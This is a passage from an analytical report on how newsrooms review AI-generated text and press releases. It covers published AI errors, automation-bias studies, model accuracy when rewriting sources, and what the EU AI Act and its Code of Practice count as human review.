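This is a stronger check than comparing a draft with a press release. Drown knows what the farmers told her, so she can recognise a false quotation even if it sounds plausible. The newsroom has also spent the time it saved on reporting rather than on producing more articles, which removes one of the main causes of light checking in the Cardiff study. By contrast, the editors say an earlier AI project found so many potential stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

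Atassi's claim that no errors got through is less convincing. She can count only the errors that somebody noticed, and she made the claim when the desk had been running for about a month. Russell and colleagues found a false claim in 5% of articles labelled human-written, so a record with no errors would be unusual for any newsroom.

The check is also weaker when a reporter does little more than forward a press release or meeting transcript to the desk. The reporter then shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk" and has no first-hand knowledge to compare with the draft. Two people checking it against the same release could both miss the same false claim.

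### When the review failed

The clearest recent failure involved AI text in supplied copy. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement bought from King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. Ten of the 15 books on its reading list did not exist, although their named authors were real. The freelancer who compiled the list admitted to the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the result. A *Sun-Times* executive said the newspaper did not normally review such supplements, because they came from a newspaper publisher and it had wrongly assumed that somebody there had edited them.

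The former journalist at *The Age* had made the same assumption about agency copy. At each stage, somebody thought the text had already been properly checked. The freelancer knew it hadn't been, and was the only person who had seen where it came from. Anyone at the newspaper could have caught the problem by looking up two or three of the titles.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing invented quotations. The reporter said he had been ill and had used AI tools to help extract quotations from a software developer's blog, but ended up with sentences the developer never wrote. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called it a serious failure of the site's standards, which already required AI-generated material to be labelled. The developer noticed the error because he knew his own words, but nobody has the same reason to notice a wrong end date for a government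 programme.

The *Sun-Times* had believed somebody had edited the supplement, and Ars Technica regarded its article as a breach of its standards. At other publishers, light review looks more deliberate. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under a single name on 8 October 2026. They covered subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources. One person working eight hours without a break would have had about nine minutes per article. Waugh put the total at around 20,000 words a day, which would take well over an hour just to read.

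Waugh's evidence that AI wrote a Quartz feature came from a detector called Made by Humans. Press Gazette, which published his article, had launched the detector a month earlier (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). The count of articles is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the detector, and nobody can check the facts of 52 articles on unrelated subjects in a day.

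McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, has argued with its journalists over whether to promise a review at all. In CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026), staff at the *Tacoma News Tribune* describe AI-generated articles that reused their work and sometimes got details slightly wrong. One reworked a story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar and left out which town the dog lived in. During contract negotiations with several newsroom unions, the company crossed out a sentence forbidding the publication of AI-generated content without human direction and editorial review. It suggested limiting the sentence to content that AI had "substantially" created, and declined to set a policy on correcting AI errors. McClatchy did not respond to the magazine's questions, so its reasons are unknown. It may have wanted to avoid a contractual dispute over every use of a spell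 checker, a fair concern, but the original sentence required very little.

The company has since cut the number of people who could do such a review. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the *Idaho Statesman*, one of its newspapers, lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors in September 2026. If the remaining editor spent a whole 7.5-hour day on twenty-minute checks, they could cover 22 articles.

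Larger newspapers have had problems too. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people have credited the detector with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Russell and colleagues had already found apparent AI text in 4.6% of opinion articles in those two newspapers and *The Washington Post* in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Outside contributors, including politicians and company executives, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, so even at newspapers with many editors, AI text gets in most easily through outside submissions.

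### Press releases written by AI

The texts organisations send to newsrooms are now often AI text themselves. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They used a statistical method to estimate the proportion of AI text in the whole collection rather than identify individual AI-written releases. The method gave false readings of only 2–3% for the period before ChatGPT. By late 2024, AI had generated or substantially modified about 24% of the text on the distribution service Newswire and 16% on PR Newswire, the service Nicholls used in his study of copying. For press releases from United Nations country teams, the figure was nearly 14%.

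Liang and colleagues thought that growth had levelled off after 2023, though they allowed that newer models might be harder to detect. But *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that when Pangram Labs scanned 178,672 releases on PR Newswire, the share with at least some AI text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. A quarter of the releases flagged over the year were entirely AI-generated. Two cheaper services, which cater more to small businesses, had nearly twice PR Newswire's rate.

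Liang and colleagues estimated the share of text written by AI, whereas Pangram counted releases that contained any AI text. The headline of Aerts's article overstates Pangram's result, because most of the flagged releases mixed human and AI text. The median flagged release was 52% AI text, so very roughly a quarter of all the text may have come from a model in June 2026. Pangram Labs profits from concern about AI text, but the trend agrees with what press officers report. In 2025, 57% of nearly 1,000 communications professionals used AI to craft releases, according to PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025). A year later it was 70% of 1,016, as reported in Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026).

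A press officer who uses AI to polish a paragraph may still know every fact in the release. A company such as HelloNation, which publishes marketing articles for local businesses in the style of news, seems less likely to know them. Pangram scanned 2,265 of HelloNation's releases and classified 2,198 as entirely AI-generated and one as human-written.

Some of the people quoted in publicity material may not be real either. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports that three experts promoted by the PR industry and quoted by many outlets appear not to exist. A journalist who insisted on speaking to them by phone or video would probably have found out. The Vinci hoax succeeded because nobody made a similar call.

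This means that a newsroom like Newsquest's may use one language model to turn a release into an article when another model wrote the release. If a person checks the article only against the release, perhaps nobody has checked either text against the facts. AI-written releases also complicate the American figures, because Pangram will flag an article pasted from one even if nobody in the newsroom has ever used a chatbot.

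### Automation bias

People who check a machine's work tend to accept it without looking for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or follow the machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Both groups had the information on screen, but when the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid.

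Doctors at many American clinics do a similar task when they review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 practising doctors to handle 18 such messages in a simulation. They had put errors into four of the drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and on average the doctors missed about two-thirds of them. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed reply unedited.

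Unlike the newsroom hoaxes, this experiment gives a catch rate of about one in three. The reviewers were qualified, knew they were responsible for the reply, and could consult the patient's record.

As in the newsroom studies, some doctors edited a draft without correcting its error. If they missed two-thirds of the errors but sent about 40% of the flawed drafts unchanged, then in roughly a quarter of the reviews they edited the draft and left the error in. They may have made the draft warmer or shorter.

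We can't infer a newsroom's catch rate from a simulation with twenty doctors. Editors are trained to look for mistakes in other people's writing, whereas a doctor answering messages between appointments mainly wants to help the patient quickly. The doctors may also have been less careful than usual because a missed error in the simulation couldn't harm a real patient. On the other hand, they were working in their own field. An editor with a draft about Medicaid or local planning law may not know enough to suspect an error, and has to look up the evidence.

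The share of flawed drafts could also matter. In the experiment, four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained an error. An AI-assisted reporter whose last 50 drafts were all accurate will probably read the next one less attentively. A better model could therefore make fewer errors while its users catch a smaller proportion of them.

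## Whether findings on press releases carry over to AI text

The argument from press releases to AI text runs as follows:

1. News desks often publish supplied copy with little visible checking.
2. They do so mainly because they lack time, trust the supplier and lose little by missing an error.
3. The same causes affect AI text.
4. So if the law lets publishers rely on their existing practices, many reviews of AI text will be nominal.

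### Testing the premises

Good evidence supports the first premise for agency copy, especially on newspaper websites. The evidence is weaker for press releases, since the Dutch journalists in Schafraad's study ignored nearly three-quarters of them and added something to most of those they used. AI text may not face the same rejection. A reporter loses nothing by deleting an unsolicited release, but an editor who has asked a model for an article already wants to publish it and would need something to replace it if they rejected the draft.

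The evidence for the second premise consists mostly of journalists' own explanations. Nobody has given a newsroom more time and counted the extra corrections. Attribution might also explain light checking. A reporter who writes "according to its manufacturer" has told readers whose claim it is, and may think that is enough. Newspapers wouldn't attribute a claim to a chatbot this way. They would be making the claim themselves, so their editors might check AI text more carefully. But attribution can't explain the light checking of agency copy, which British newspapers mostly ran without crediting the agency.

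The third premise needs a separate answer for each cause. Some publishers clearly face the same shortage of time. Maher reports that Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, said its AI-assisted reporters helped because "we've got a lot more space to fill" now that newspapers carry fewer adverts. The American publisher Gannett told GBH News (2025) that AI allowed it to "expand coverage" and freed journalists for in-depth reporting. One of its tools, Espresso, drafts articles from community announcements. If a publisher uses the saved time to produce more articles, each still gets only a short check. Cleveland.com kept its output constant, so the shortage depends on what owners do with the technology.

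The comparison is weakest on trust. German editors are allowed to rely on a recognised news agency but have to fact-check a model's output, and most journalists have probably heard of AI inventing quotations. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is Press Gazette's running list of such failures. CJR reports that Cleveland.com has two people check each article from its AI desk, although its editor, Chris Quinn, compares AI to Microsoft Excel.

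Employers can weaken this distrust. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that McClatchy tells its journalists that its Content Scaling Agent, which turns their stories into versions for different audiences, "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the error. A McClatchy executive said they had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a line he found unclear. If reporters can miss an error in a version of their own story, an editor who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to do better.

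Outlets may currently have a stronger incentive to catch AI errors than ordinary ones, because AI errors embarrass them more. *The New York Times* had to publish an editors' note after it quoted an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as his own words. The reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned", according to the note, which Willison (2026) reproduces. A wrong figure copied from a press release seldom attracts such attention. The risk of embarrassment should make editors more careful with quotations, but it will have less effect on how they check facts that nobody is likely to dispute, and it may fade as AI errors become familiar.

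Some publishers also have little money for checking. Waugh notes in his article on Quartz that it has become harder to make money from web journalism as traffic from Google and social media falls.

The conclusion therefore seems right for publishers that use AI mainly to produce more text at lower cost. It is less convincing for newsrooms that distrust AI drafts and leave time to check them. The premises support the claim that many reviews are nominal, but not that most are. Because the exemption lets publishers leave off the label if they review the text, it gives them a reason to do some review, but no more than the rule requires.

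### Why errors in AI text can be harder to notice

People and language models tend to make different mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies the errors in 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023. Some were slips such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons, or "per barrel" for "per gallon". Others were names written with the wrong characters but the same pronunciation. Only one of 620 false answers from language models contained an error of these kinds. The models more often gave a wrong number with the right number of digits, or confused one former prime minister with another.

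An editor may notice that a two-ton shipment is absurdly small but has no such clue when a wrong number is plausible. The comparison is imperfect because the models were answering questions rather than rewriting articles, and researchers deliberately induced many of the errors.

Extensive editing doesn't necessarily catch plausible errors either. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says his book about AI and truth went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. After publication, he learned that 26 quotations did not hold up. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. By his account, obvious errors such as dead links were easy to catch, but some that "read cleanly" survived. He has an interest in presenting the editing as thorough, but a reporter found one of the false quotations by asking him for its source.

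A press release usually names someone a reporter can call, and the organisation must answer for its claims. Nobody outside the newsroom is responsible for a sentence that a model added. This difference is smaller when the supplier is fake. Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that outlets quoted an expert who did not exist. Tobitt reports that the *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the invoice carried a different name.

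AI also removes a limit on volume. An agency could supply only as many stories as its reporters could write, but a newsroom with a language model can publish as many as somebody will approve. If the number of articles triples and the number of editors stays the same, editors have a third as much time to check each one, and they could not tell from the individual drafts that this was no longer enough.

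The editor may also have written the prompt. Someone who chose the angle may readily accept a draft that confirms it. But that person has probably read the source material and is well placed to notice where the draft departs from it. No newsroom study has compared editors who wrote the prompt with colleagues who did not, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

### Why AI text can be easier to check

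A press officer selects facts to make an organisation look good, but AI text usually isn't meant to sell a product. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the AI tools in three web browsers summarise 13,777 American political articles. The summaries of 87% of the articles with clickbait or sensationalism contained none, and the summaries of 56% of the angry articles were calmer.

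AI can make much the same changes to tone and readability that journalists make to press releases, so the editor of an AI draft has less surface work to do. Some editors will use the time saved to check facts, but others will approve the text because it is neutral and readable. A calmer tone doesn't undo the supplier's selection of facts, and it can make a company's claim look like independent reporting.

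The biggest advantage of editing AI text rather than a press release is that the editor has the source material. In all 148 exchanges that Brigham and colleagues found in the chatbot logs, the journalist had given the model some text to work from. A newsroom can compare such a draft with its source in a few minutes. It can seldom check a press release this way, because the organisation that issued it keeps most of the underlying evidence.

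Software can help with this comparison. Xia and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 to check whether the original article supported each sentence of a summary, and its answers matched human judgements for 94% of 880 sentences.

Software did much worse without a source to compare against. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in *Nikkei* articles and asked GPT-5.4 to use its own knowledge to mark the wrong words. It found 39% of them, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 52%. On 147 real errors that *Nikkei* had corrected, the F1 score was 17%. Those errors had already got past the newspaper's editors, so they were probably harder to spot than average. A newer model with access to a search engine would probably do better, but it would still need to find evidence that the supplier may never have published.

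### How accurately models rewrite a source

Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026. On average, the original article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Most inaccuracies were imprecise wording or added background that tended to be true. Made-up claims appeared in under 1% of sentences.

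The summaries the researchers examined by hand averaged about ten sentences (880 / 90), so if 2.5% of sentences are contradicted, there is about one for every four summaries (10 × 2.5% = 0.25). Many of these contradictions were small, such as a plural that should have been singular. At the same rate, an AI-assisted reporter who handles 14 stories a day could still expect three or four contradicted sentences in a day's drafts.

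Error rates are much higher when AI assistants answer questions about the news, which is harder than rewriting a press release because the assistants must first find the information. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public media organisations, found a significant problem in 45% of such answers and a major accuracy issue in 20%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

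Models can also get the facts roughly right while overstating how certain they are. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them small, to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Between 44% and 75% of each model's rewrites changed the degree of certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. If that ratio applied here, the models made between about 27% and 50% of the findings sound more certain. Earlier research suggests that human-written coverage inflates around 30%. Changing the instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These percentages are approximate because people agreed only weakly about which of two texts was more certain.

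Other errors depend on the material. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had three models rewrite clinical trial records and scored the results from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models scored 2.73 on statistics but only 1.55 on avoiding unsupported claims. This evidence is limited because one person scored just 51 pairs of texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts stayed close in meaning to the originals but lost some numbers and names. An editor therefore has to look for omissions as well as additions.

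Newer models often make fewer errors, but not always. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 15.9% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.9% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 6.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a rate of 16.1%. The models that have long since replaced these may well have lower error rates, but the comparison shows why a newsroom should test its own model on its own kind of material.

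### One press release by two routes

Suppose HydroNova, the invented filter company, announces in a press release that its product removed 99% of microplastics in laboratory tests, but the laboratory's report gives 79%. The release also quotes the company's chief engineer: "We hope the filter will work with hot water too."

One newspaper prints the release almost word for word. Another has a model rewrite it, and the engineer's quotation becomes "The filter works with hot water too." The first article has one error and the second has two. Different checks would find them:

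| What the editor does | Finds the inflated figure? | Finds the altered quotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and style | No | No |
| Compares the article with the release | No | Yes |
| Reads the quotation back to the engineer | Probably not | Probably |
| Reads the laboratory report | Yes | No |

At the first newspaper, comparing the article with the release would only confirm that the copying was accurate. At the second, the same comparison would catch the altered quotation, and the editor could truthfully say that the review had found and corrected an error, but the 99% figure would still be in the article. An editor with ten minutes will probably choose the comparison, because HydroNova might take days to send the laboratory report, or never send it.

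HydroNova is unlikely to complain about either error, since both make its product look better. The software developer whom Ars Technica misquoted noticed that he had never written the words attributed to him, but a company has less reason to object to a misquotation that flatters it.

Judged by text overlap, the rewritten article would also look more independent because it shares fewer words with the release, although it contains no new reporting. The model might even have removed the words "according to HydroNova", so readers would not know that the 99% came from the company selling the filter. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) identified this kind of omission when models rewrote Danish news articles in another newspaper's style.

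### Predicting effort and predicting errors

The research on supplied copy supports a prediction about effort: where editors have little time and little to lose, they will often approve AI text without checking its claims against outside evidence. It can't provide an error rate for AI text, because that also depends on the drafts:

published errors = errors in the drafts × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose editors catch 20% of errors. If 100 drafts contain 40 errors, 32 get published. If a better model makes only five errors in 100 drafts, four get published. Readers see eight times as many errors in the first case, even though the editors worked equally hard in both.

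We also can't apply a catch rate from the press release studies to AI text. In Sumner and colleagues' 2014 study, 19% of the news stories about releases with an exaggerated causal claim did not repeat the exaggeration. With the same effort, editors might catch a much larger share of altered quotations, because the correct wording is in the release, and a much smaller share of plausible figures that the model added.

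Newsrooms that keep their AI drafts could test the prediction about effort. If it is right, editors at high-volume publishers will change the wording of many drafts but rarely correct factual errors, even in drafts known to contain them. If editors regularly correct such errors using evidence from outside the source material, the third premise is wrong for those newsrooms.

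## What European law counts as human review, and how it could be proved

The editor corrected a street name and approved the swimming pool story in about a minute. That would not have qualified for the review exemption, at least as the European Commission interprets it. The Commission's Guidelines of July 2026 call for something close to substantive review, but a publisher can rely on the exemption without keeping any record that someone reviewed a particular article.

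### The tests for review and editorial control

The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A publisher can instead rely on editorial control, which someone such as an editor-in-chief must actually exercise. That person needs the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its information is accurate and its sources are trustworthy.

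The Commission says human review does not include checks of spelling and grammar, automated review, or quick approval by an editor who does not engage with the substance. Having an editorial policy is not enough either. Bloomberg had sensible rules but ignored them when it published the false Vinci release, and a newsroom that did the same with AI drafts would fail the Commission's test. One person putting their name to 52 articles a day on unrelated subjects, as at Quartz, would almost certainly fail too.

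An editor can use software to decide where to look, but has to examine the substance personally. In one of the Commission's examples of insufficient review, a second AI system reviews and edits an AI-generated article before a human corrects the grammar.

The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after an editor has approved the text. Suppose an editor approves an article which says that HydroNova, the invented filter company, hopes its filter will work with hot water. An AI tool then shortens the article for mobile readers and changes this to a claim that the filter does work with hot water. The publisher has to review the short version or label it. The same would apply to the versions of finished stories that McClatchy's tool produces for different audiences, if the company published them for readers in the EU.

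These tests would exclude most of the nominal reviews described so far, but they leave some questions open, most importantly what an editor has to check the facts against. An editor who compares an AI draft with HydroNova's release has checked facts in one sense, but would not discover that the laboratory report gives 79% instead of 99%. The Commission does not specify which evidence the editor must consult, but its reference to trustworthy sources suggests that the editor should at least ask whether a company is a reliable source on its own product.

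Some of the Commission's examples are also looser than its definitions. AI-generated public safety warnings qualify if an official approves them before they go out and the agency takes responsibility. The Commission presumably means more than a glance, but it mentions only approval. AI-generated sustainability reports on a listed company's website qualify after review by professionals such as the company's own compliance staff. So the reviewer need not be independent of the organisation making the claims, which matters for press releases.

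Finally, the Commission says that its definitions leave media companies' existing procedures and professional standards intact. This should not allow a newspaper to treat AI drafts like agency copy, which its professional standards let it publish without a check, because the Commission makes fact-checking a minimum. Treating the two alike would also conflict with German press law, which lets editors trust a recognised agency but not a language model. Still, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act requires.

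### From approval records to policies

The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026, covers proof of review in the last of its four commitments for deployers. Media companies that sign the Code can apply their existing procedures if they already follow editorial standards and come under media regulation or a self-regulatory system. All other signatories need a policy for reviewing text before publication. The policy must name the person or company with editorial responsibility and describe the organisational measures and staff devoted to review. It can be simpler for smaller organisations and can build on existing procedures. These signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts.

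The first draft was stricter. A group of experts published it on 17 December 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* lists the documents a deployer would have needed to leave off the label. The European Commission (2026) released the next draft, a compromise, in March.

| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code, June 2026 |
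|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Identity of the responsible person | Name, role and contact details | Name, role and contact details |
| How review works | Review measures applied | Overview of measures and staff | Overview of measures and staff |
| What happened to the text | Date of approval and a reference to the final version | "Minimal documentation" that published text had undergone review; further details optional | No record of individual reviews; further details optional |

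The March draft was ambiguous about what signatories had to document. It required documents demonstrating that their published AI text had undergone review, which sounds like evidence about actual articles, but the only compulsory contents were a named person and an overview of procedures. Media companies could already use their existing processes to demonstrate compliance. *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), by another law firm, HSF Kramer, expected deployers to need documented procedures, which would set a higher standard for informal review. The final version resolved the ambiguity by adding that no one has to document individual reviews.

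An editorial policy does not count as a review under the Guidelines, but it is the main evidence that the Code requires from a signatory outside the media to show that it reviews its text. The two are compatible, since a publisher can have a duty to review every article without a duty to record every review. But an authority that sees only the policy cannot tell whether a particular article was reviewed.

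The account of staff could help show whether reviews were nominal. Anyone who knows how many articles a company publishes can divide the available working time by that number, as with Newsquest's half hour per story or Quartz's nine minutes. This gives an upper limit on the average time for checking an article, and a very low limit would be good evidence that the reviews were nominal. However, the news companies to which this calculation applies most directly can usually rely on their existing procedures, so they don't have to write such an account for the Code.

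### The case for light records

The Code provides that its rules on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. A detailed review log could threaten all three. It might show that a reporter had checked a figure with a particular civil servant, or that an editor had hesitated over a story about a minister. A government that could demand such logs could learn who talks to the press and choose to inspect the newspapers that criticise it most.

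American press organisations have argued similarly against New York's FAIR News Act, a bill on labelling AI-generated news. In Ethics and Journalism's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that officials who make decisions for news organisations will be tempted to skew public debate in their own favour. FIRE, a free-speech group, fears the bill would discourage critical coverage of the officials who enforce it. Their legal arguments rest on the American Constitution, but their concern about giving officials a reason to look inside newsrooms applies equally in Europe.

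In one respect it is stronger there. An authority enforcing a simple labelling rule only has to find out whether AI wrote the text, but under the European rule it may also have to judge whether an editor checked the text well enough, which is much more intrusive.

Keeping records also takes time. If Newsquest's team spent one minute logging the review of each of its 9,000 stories a month, the logging would take 150 hours, about one full-time job. The team might take some of that time from checking the stories.

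But a policy is of little use if nobody can tell whether the newsroom follows it. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, an American journalists' union, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that these are "not enforceable". Bloomberg's written rules, for example, would have impressed any inspector. The records in the December draft were also not intrusive, since a date, a responsible person and a reference to the final version reveal nothing about sources. A publisher that objected even to these could have labelled its AI text instead.

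The press-freedom argument therefore seems strong against giving authorities routine access to notes and drafts, but weak against a short approval record that the publisher keeps. The change to the Code may still have done less harm than critics would think, because the editor who approved the swimming pool story in a minute could have filled in the December record accurately, with a name, a date and a link to the final article. That record would have shown that a review took place, but it would take different evidence to prove whether the review was nominal or substantive.

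### Unreviewed text with a responsible publisher

The Code also seems to differ from Article 50(4) on which texts need a label. Article 50(4) requires one if either review or editorial responsibility is missing. The Code calls text that needs a label "published text" and defines it as text without review or control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility", which means both have to be missing.

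| Review or editorial control? | Editorial responsibility? | Label required by Article 50(4)? | "Published text" under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most in practice because it covers unreviewed AI articles from news publishers, who nearly always accept legal responsibility for what they publish. Taken literally, the Code's labelling commitments would not apply to these articles. The commitments would mainly affect websites that nobody admits to running, and those websites are unlikely to sign a voluntary code.

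The drafters can hardly have intended the literal reading. The commitment on review requires signatories to ensure that "published text" is reviewed before release, but by definition such text has had no review. The Code also quotes Article 50(4) in full, and the Commission, in its later Guidelines, calls the two conditions for the exemption cumulative. The drafters more likely tried to express the opposite of "review and responsibility" by negating each half, and forgot to change the "and" to "or".

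Two accounts of the Code omit editorial responsibility when they describe the text it covers. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, from Malta's data protection authority, refers to text without human review or editorial control. *Transparency of AI-generated content*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, mentions only the lack of human review. Both correctly include the third row but miss the second, in which someone has reviewed the text but nobody takes responsibility for it.

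A voluntary code cannot change the Act, so a publisher that leaves unreviewed AI articles unlabelled breaks the law regardless of the Code's definition. The slip could still cause trouble, because the authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the Code, and a signatory that left such articles unlabelled could claim that it had.

The meaning of "editorial responsibility" is a further complication. The Commission describes it as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, but also wants it interpreted in line with European media law. There, the term means effective control over the selection and organisation of what a media company publishes, whether or not the company is legally liable. If software picks the topics, writes the articles and posts them, perhaps nobody has effective control in that sense, even though the legal notice names a company. The articles would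 then move from the third row to the fourth, and the Code would cover them after all. But the company could reply that it exercised control when it set up the software. The Article requires a label on unreviewed text in both rows, so the articles would need one either way.

### Three articles from one press release

HydroNova's release about its filter shows how the tests work. Advertisements and product descriptions generally fall outside the labelling duty unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The duty would almost certainly cover a news article about removing microplastics from drinking water.

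If a newspaper's AI tool rewrites a press release and changes only a few words, the newspaper is the deployer because it decided to use the tool. It probably can't argue that the changes were too small to matter, because Article 50(4) has no exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. Article 50(2) does have that exception, but it is a separate rule that requires providers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output.

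The newspaper therefore has to label the article unless an editor has reviewed it. Correcting the style does not count as a review, but obtaining the laboratory report and changing 99% to 79% does. It is harder to decide whether carefully comparing the article with the release counts. If the article says that the filter removes 99% of microplastics "according to HydroNova", the editor could say that every fact in the sentence is correct, because the company does claim this.

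Comparing an AI draft with the press release should not be enough when a company with something to sell makes a surprising claim, because the editor has done nothing to assess the source. It might be enough for a release from a public authority. A German newspaper, which is already allowed to rely on official statements, could reasonably argue that checking an AI draft against the council's announcement about its swimming pool was an adequate review.

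In the second version, a reporter adds a quotation from a university water chemist. By Schafraad's measures, the article now has new content and an additional source. Under the Guidelines, whether this counts as review depends on what the reporter learned from the call. If the chemist had read the laboratory report and pointed out the lower figure, the quotation would be evidence of a real review. If she said only that microplastics are a growing concern, the newspaper would have no more evidence of review than before.

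Piasecki and colleagues' proposal to require a substantial transformation would give a different result, because one quotation would probably not be enough, even if it exposed the wrong figure. An outsider with the draft can apply their test by comparing it with the published text. But the test measures rewriting, so it would deny the exemption to an editor who checked every claim in a good draft and had to change only one number. The Commission's test is better targeted at review itself, but compliance with it is harder to verify.

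**The AI-written release.** In the third version, HydroNova's press office generates the release with a chatbot, and the newspaper prints it without using AI. The newspaper is not a deployer, so it needs neither a label nor the exemption, and the AI Act does not require its editors to check anything. The Commission "strongly" encourages anyone who passes on a labelled text to keep the label, but does not require it.

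HydroNova is the deployer. If it puts the release on its website, the release counts as published because anyone can read it. An email to a few reporters might not count, because the Commission excludes text that only a small, closed group can see. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps so that a label reaches the final audience, for example through contracts with distributors. But HydroNova can itself use the exemption from labelling if a knowledgeable member of staff checks the release and the company takes editorial responsibility. That person should notice that the laboratory report gives 79%, but also has an incentive to prefer the higher figure.

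The newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article with no label and no independent check without breaking the AI Act. It could still breach other rules, such as the German duty to check news before publication. This is unlikely to be rare, since so many press releases now contain AI text.

The rule also gives the newspaper a perverse incentive to leave the boasting in the release. If it uses its own AI tool to remove the boasting, it becomes a deployer and has to review or label the result, but it has no such duty if it prints the release as it stands. The wire service defence gives American editors a similar reason to leave agency copy alone.

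### Who enforces the rule

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which also supervise product safety. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. This is an improvement for readers, because someone who complains about an unlabelled AI article does not need to have suffered personal harm, as a claimant in a German civil court does. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for labels only if a company uses an AI system built on a model that the company itself provides.

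Suppose a reader complains about an unlabelled article with a false savings figure. The authority first has to establish that AI wrote or rewrote the article. A detector's result would be a reason to ask, but weak evidence alone, given how often GPTZero and Pangram disagreed. The authority then has to decide whether anyone reviewed the text. The false figure doesn't prove that nobody did, because careful reviewers miss errors too.

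The publisher's answer will depend partly on whether it has signed the Code. Signatories can point to the measures they have committed to, and an authority may reduce a fine if they have implemented them. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply, preferably by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and these companies are likely to receive more requests for information. A media company that has signed would presumably describe its normal editorial procedures, and the authority would then have to find out some other way whether the staff had followed them.

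Timing records can expose an extremely quick approval. In the Vinci case, French investigators could work out how quickly Bloomberg published from the times of the release and the first dispatch. Many publishing systems also save successive versions of an article, so an authority might be able to see that an editor opened a draft and approved it within a minute. These records are much less useful when an editor had the draft open for twenty minutes, because they don't show whether the editor was checking it.

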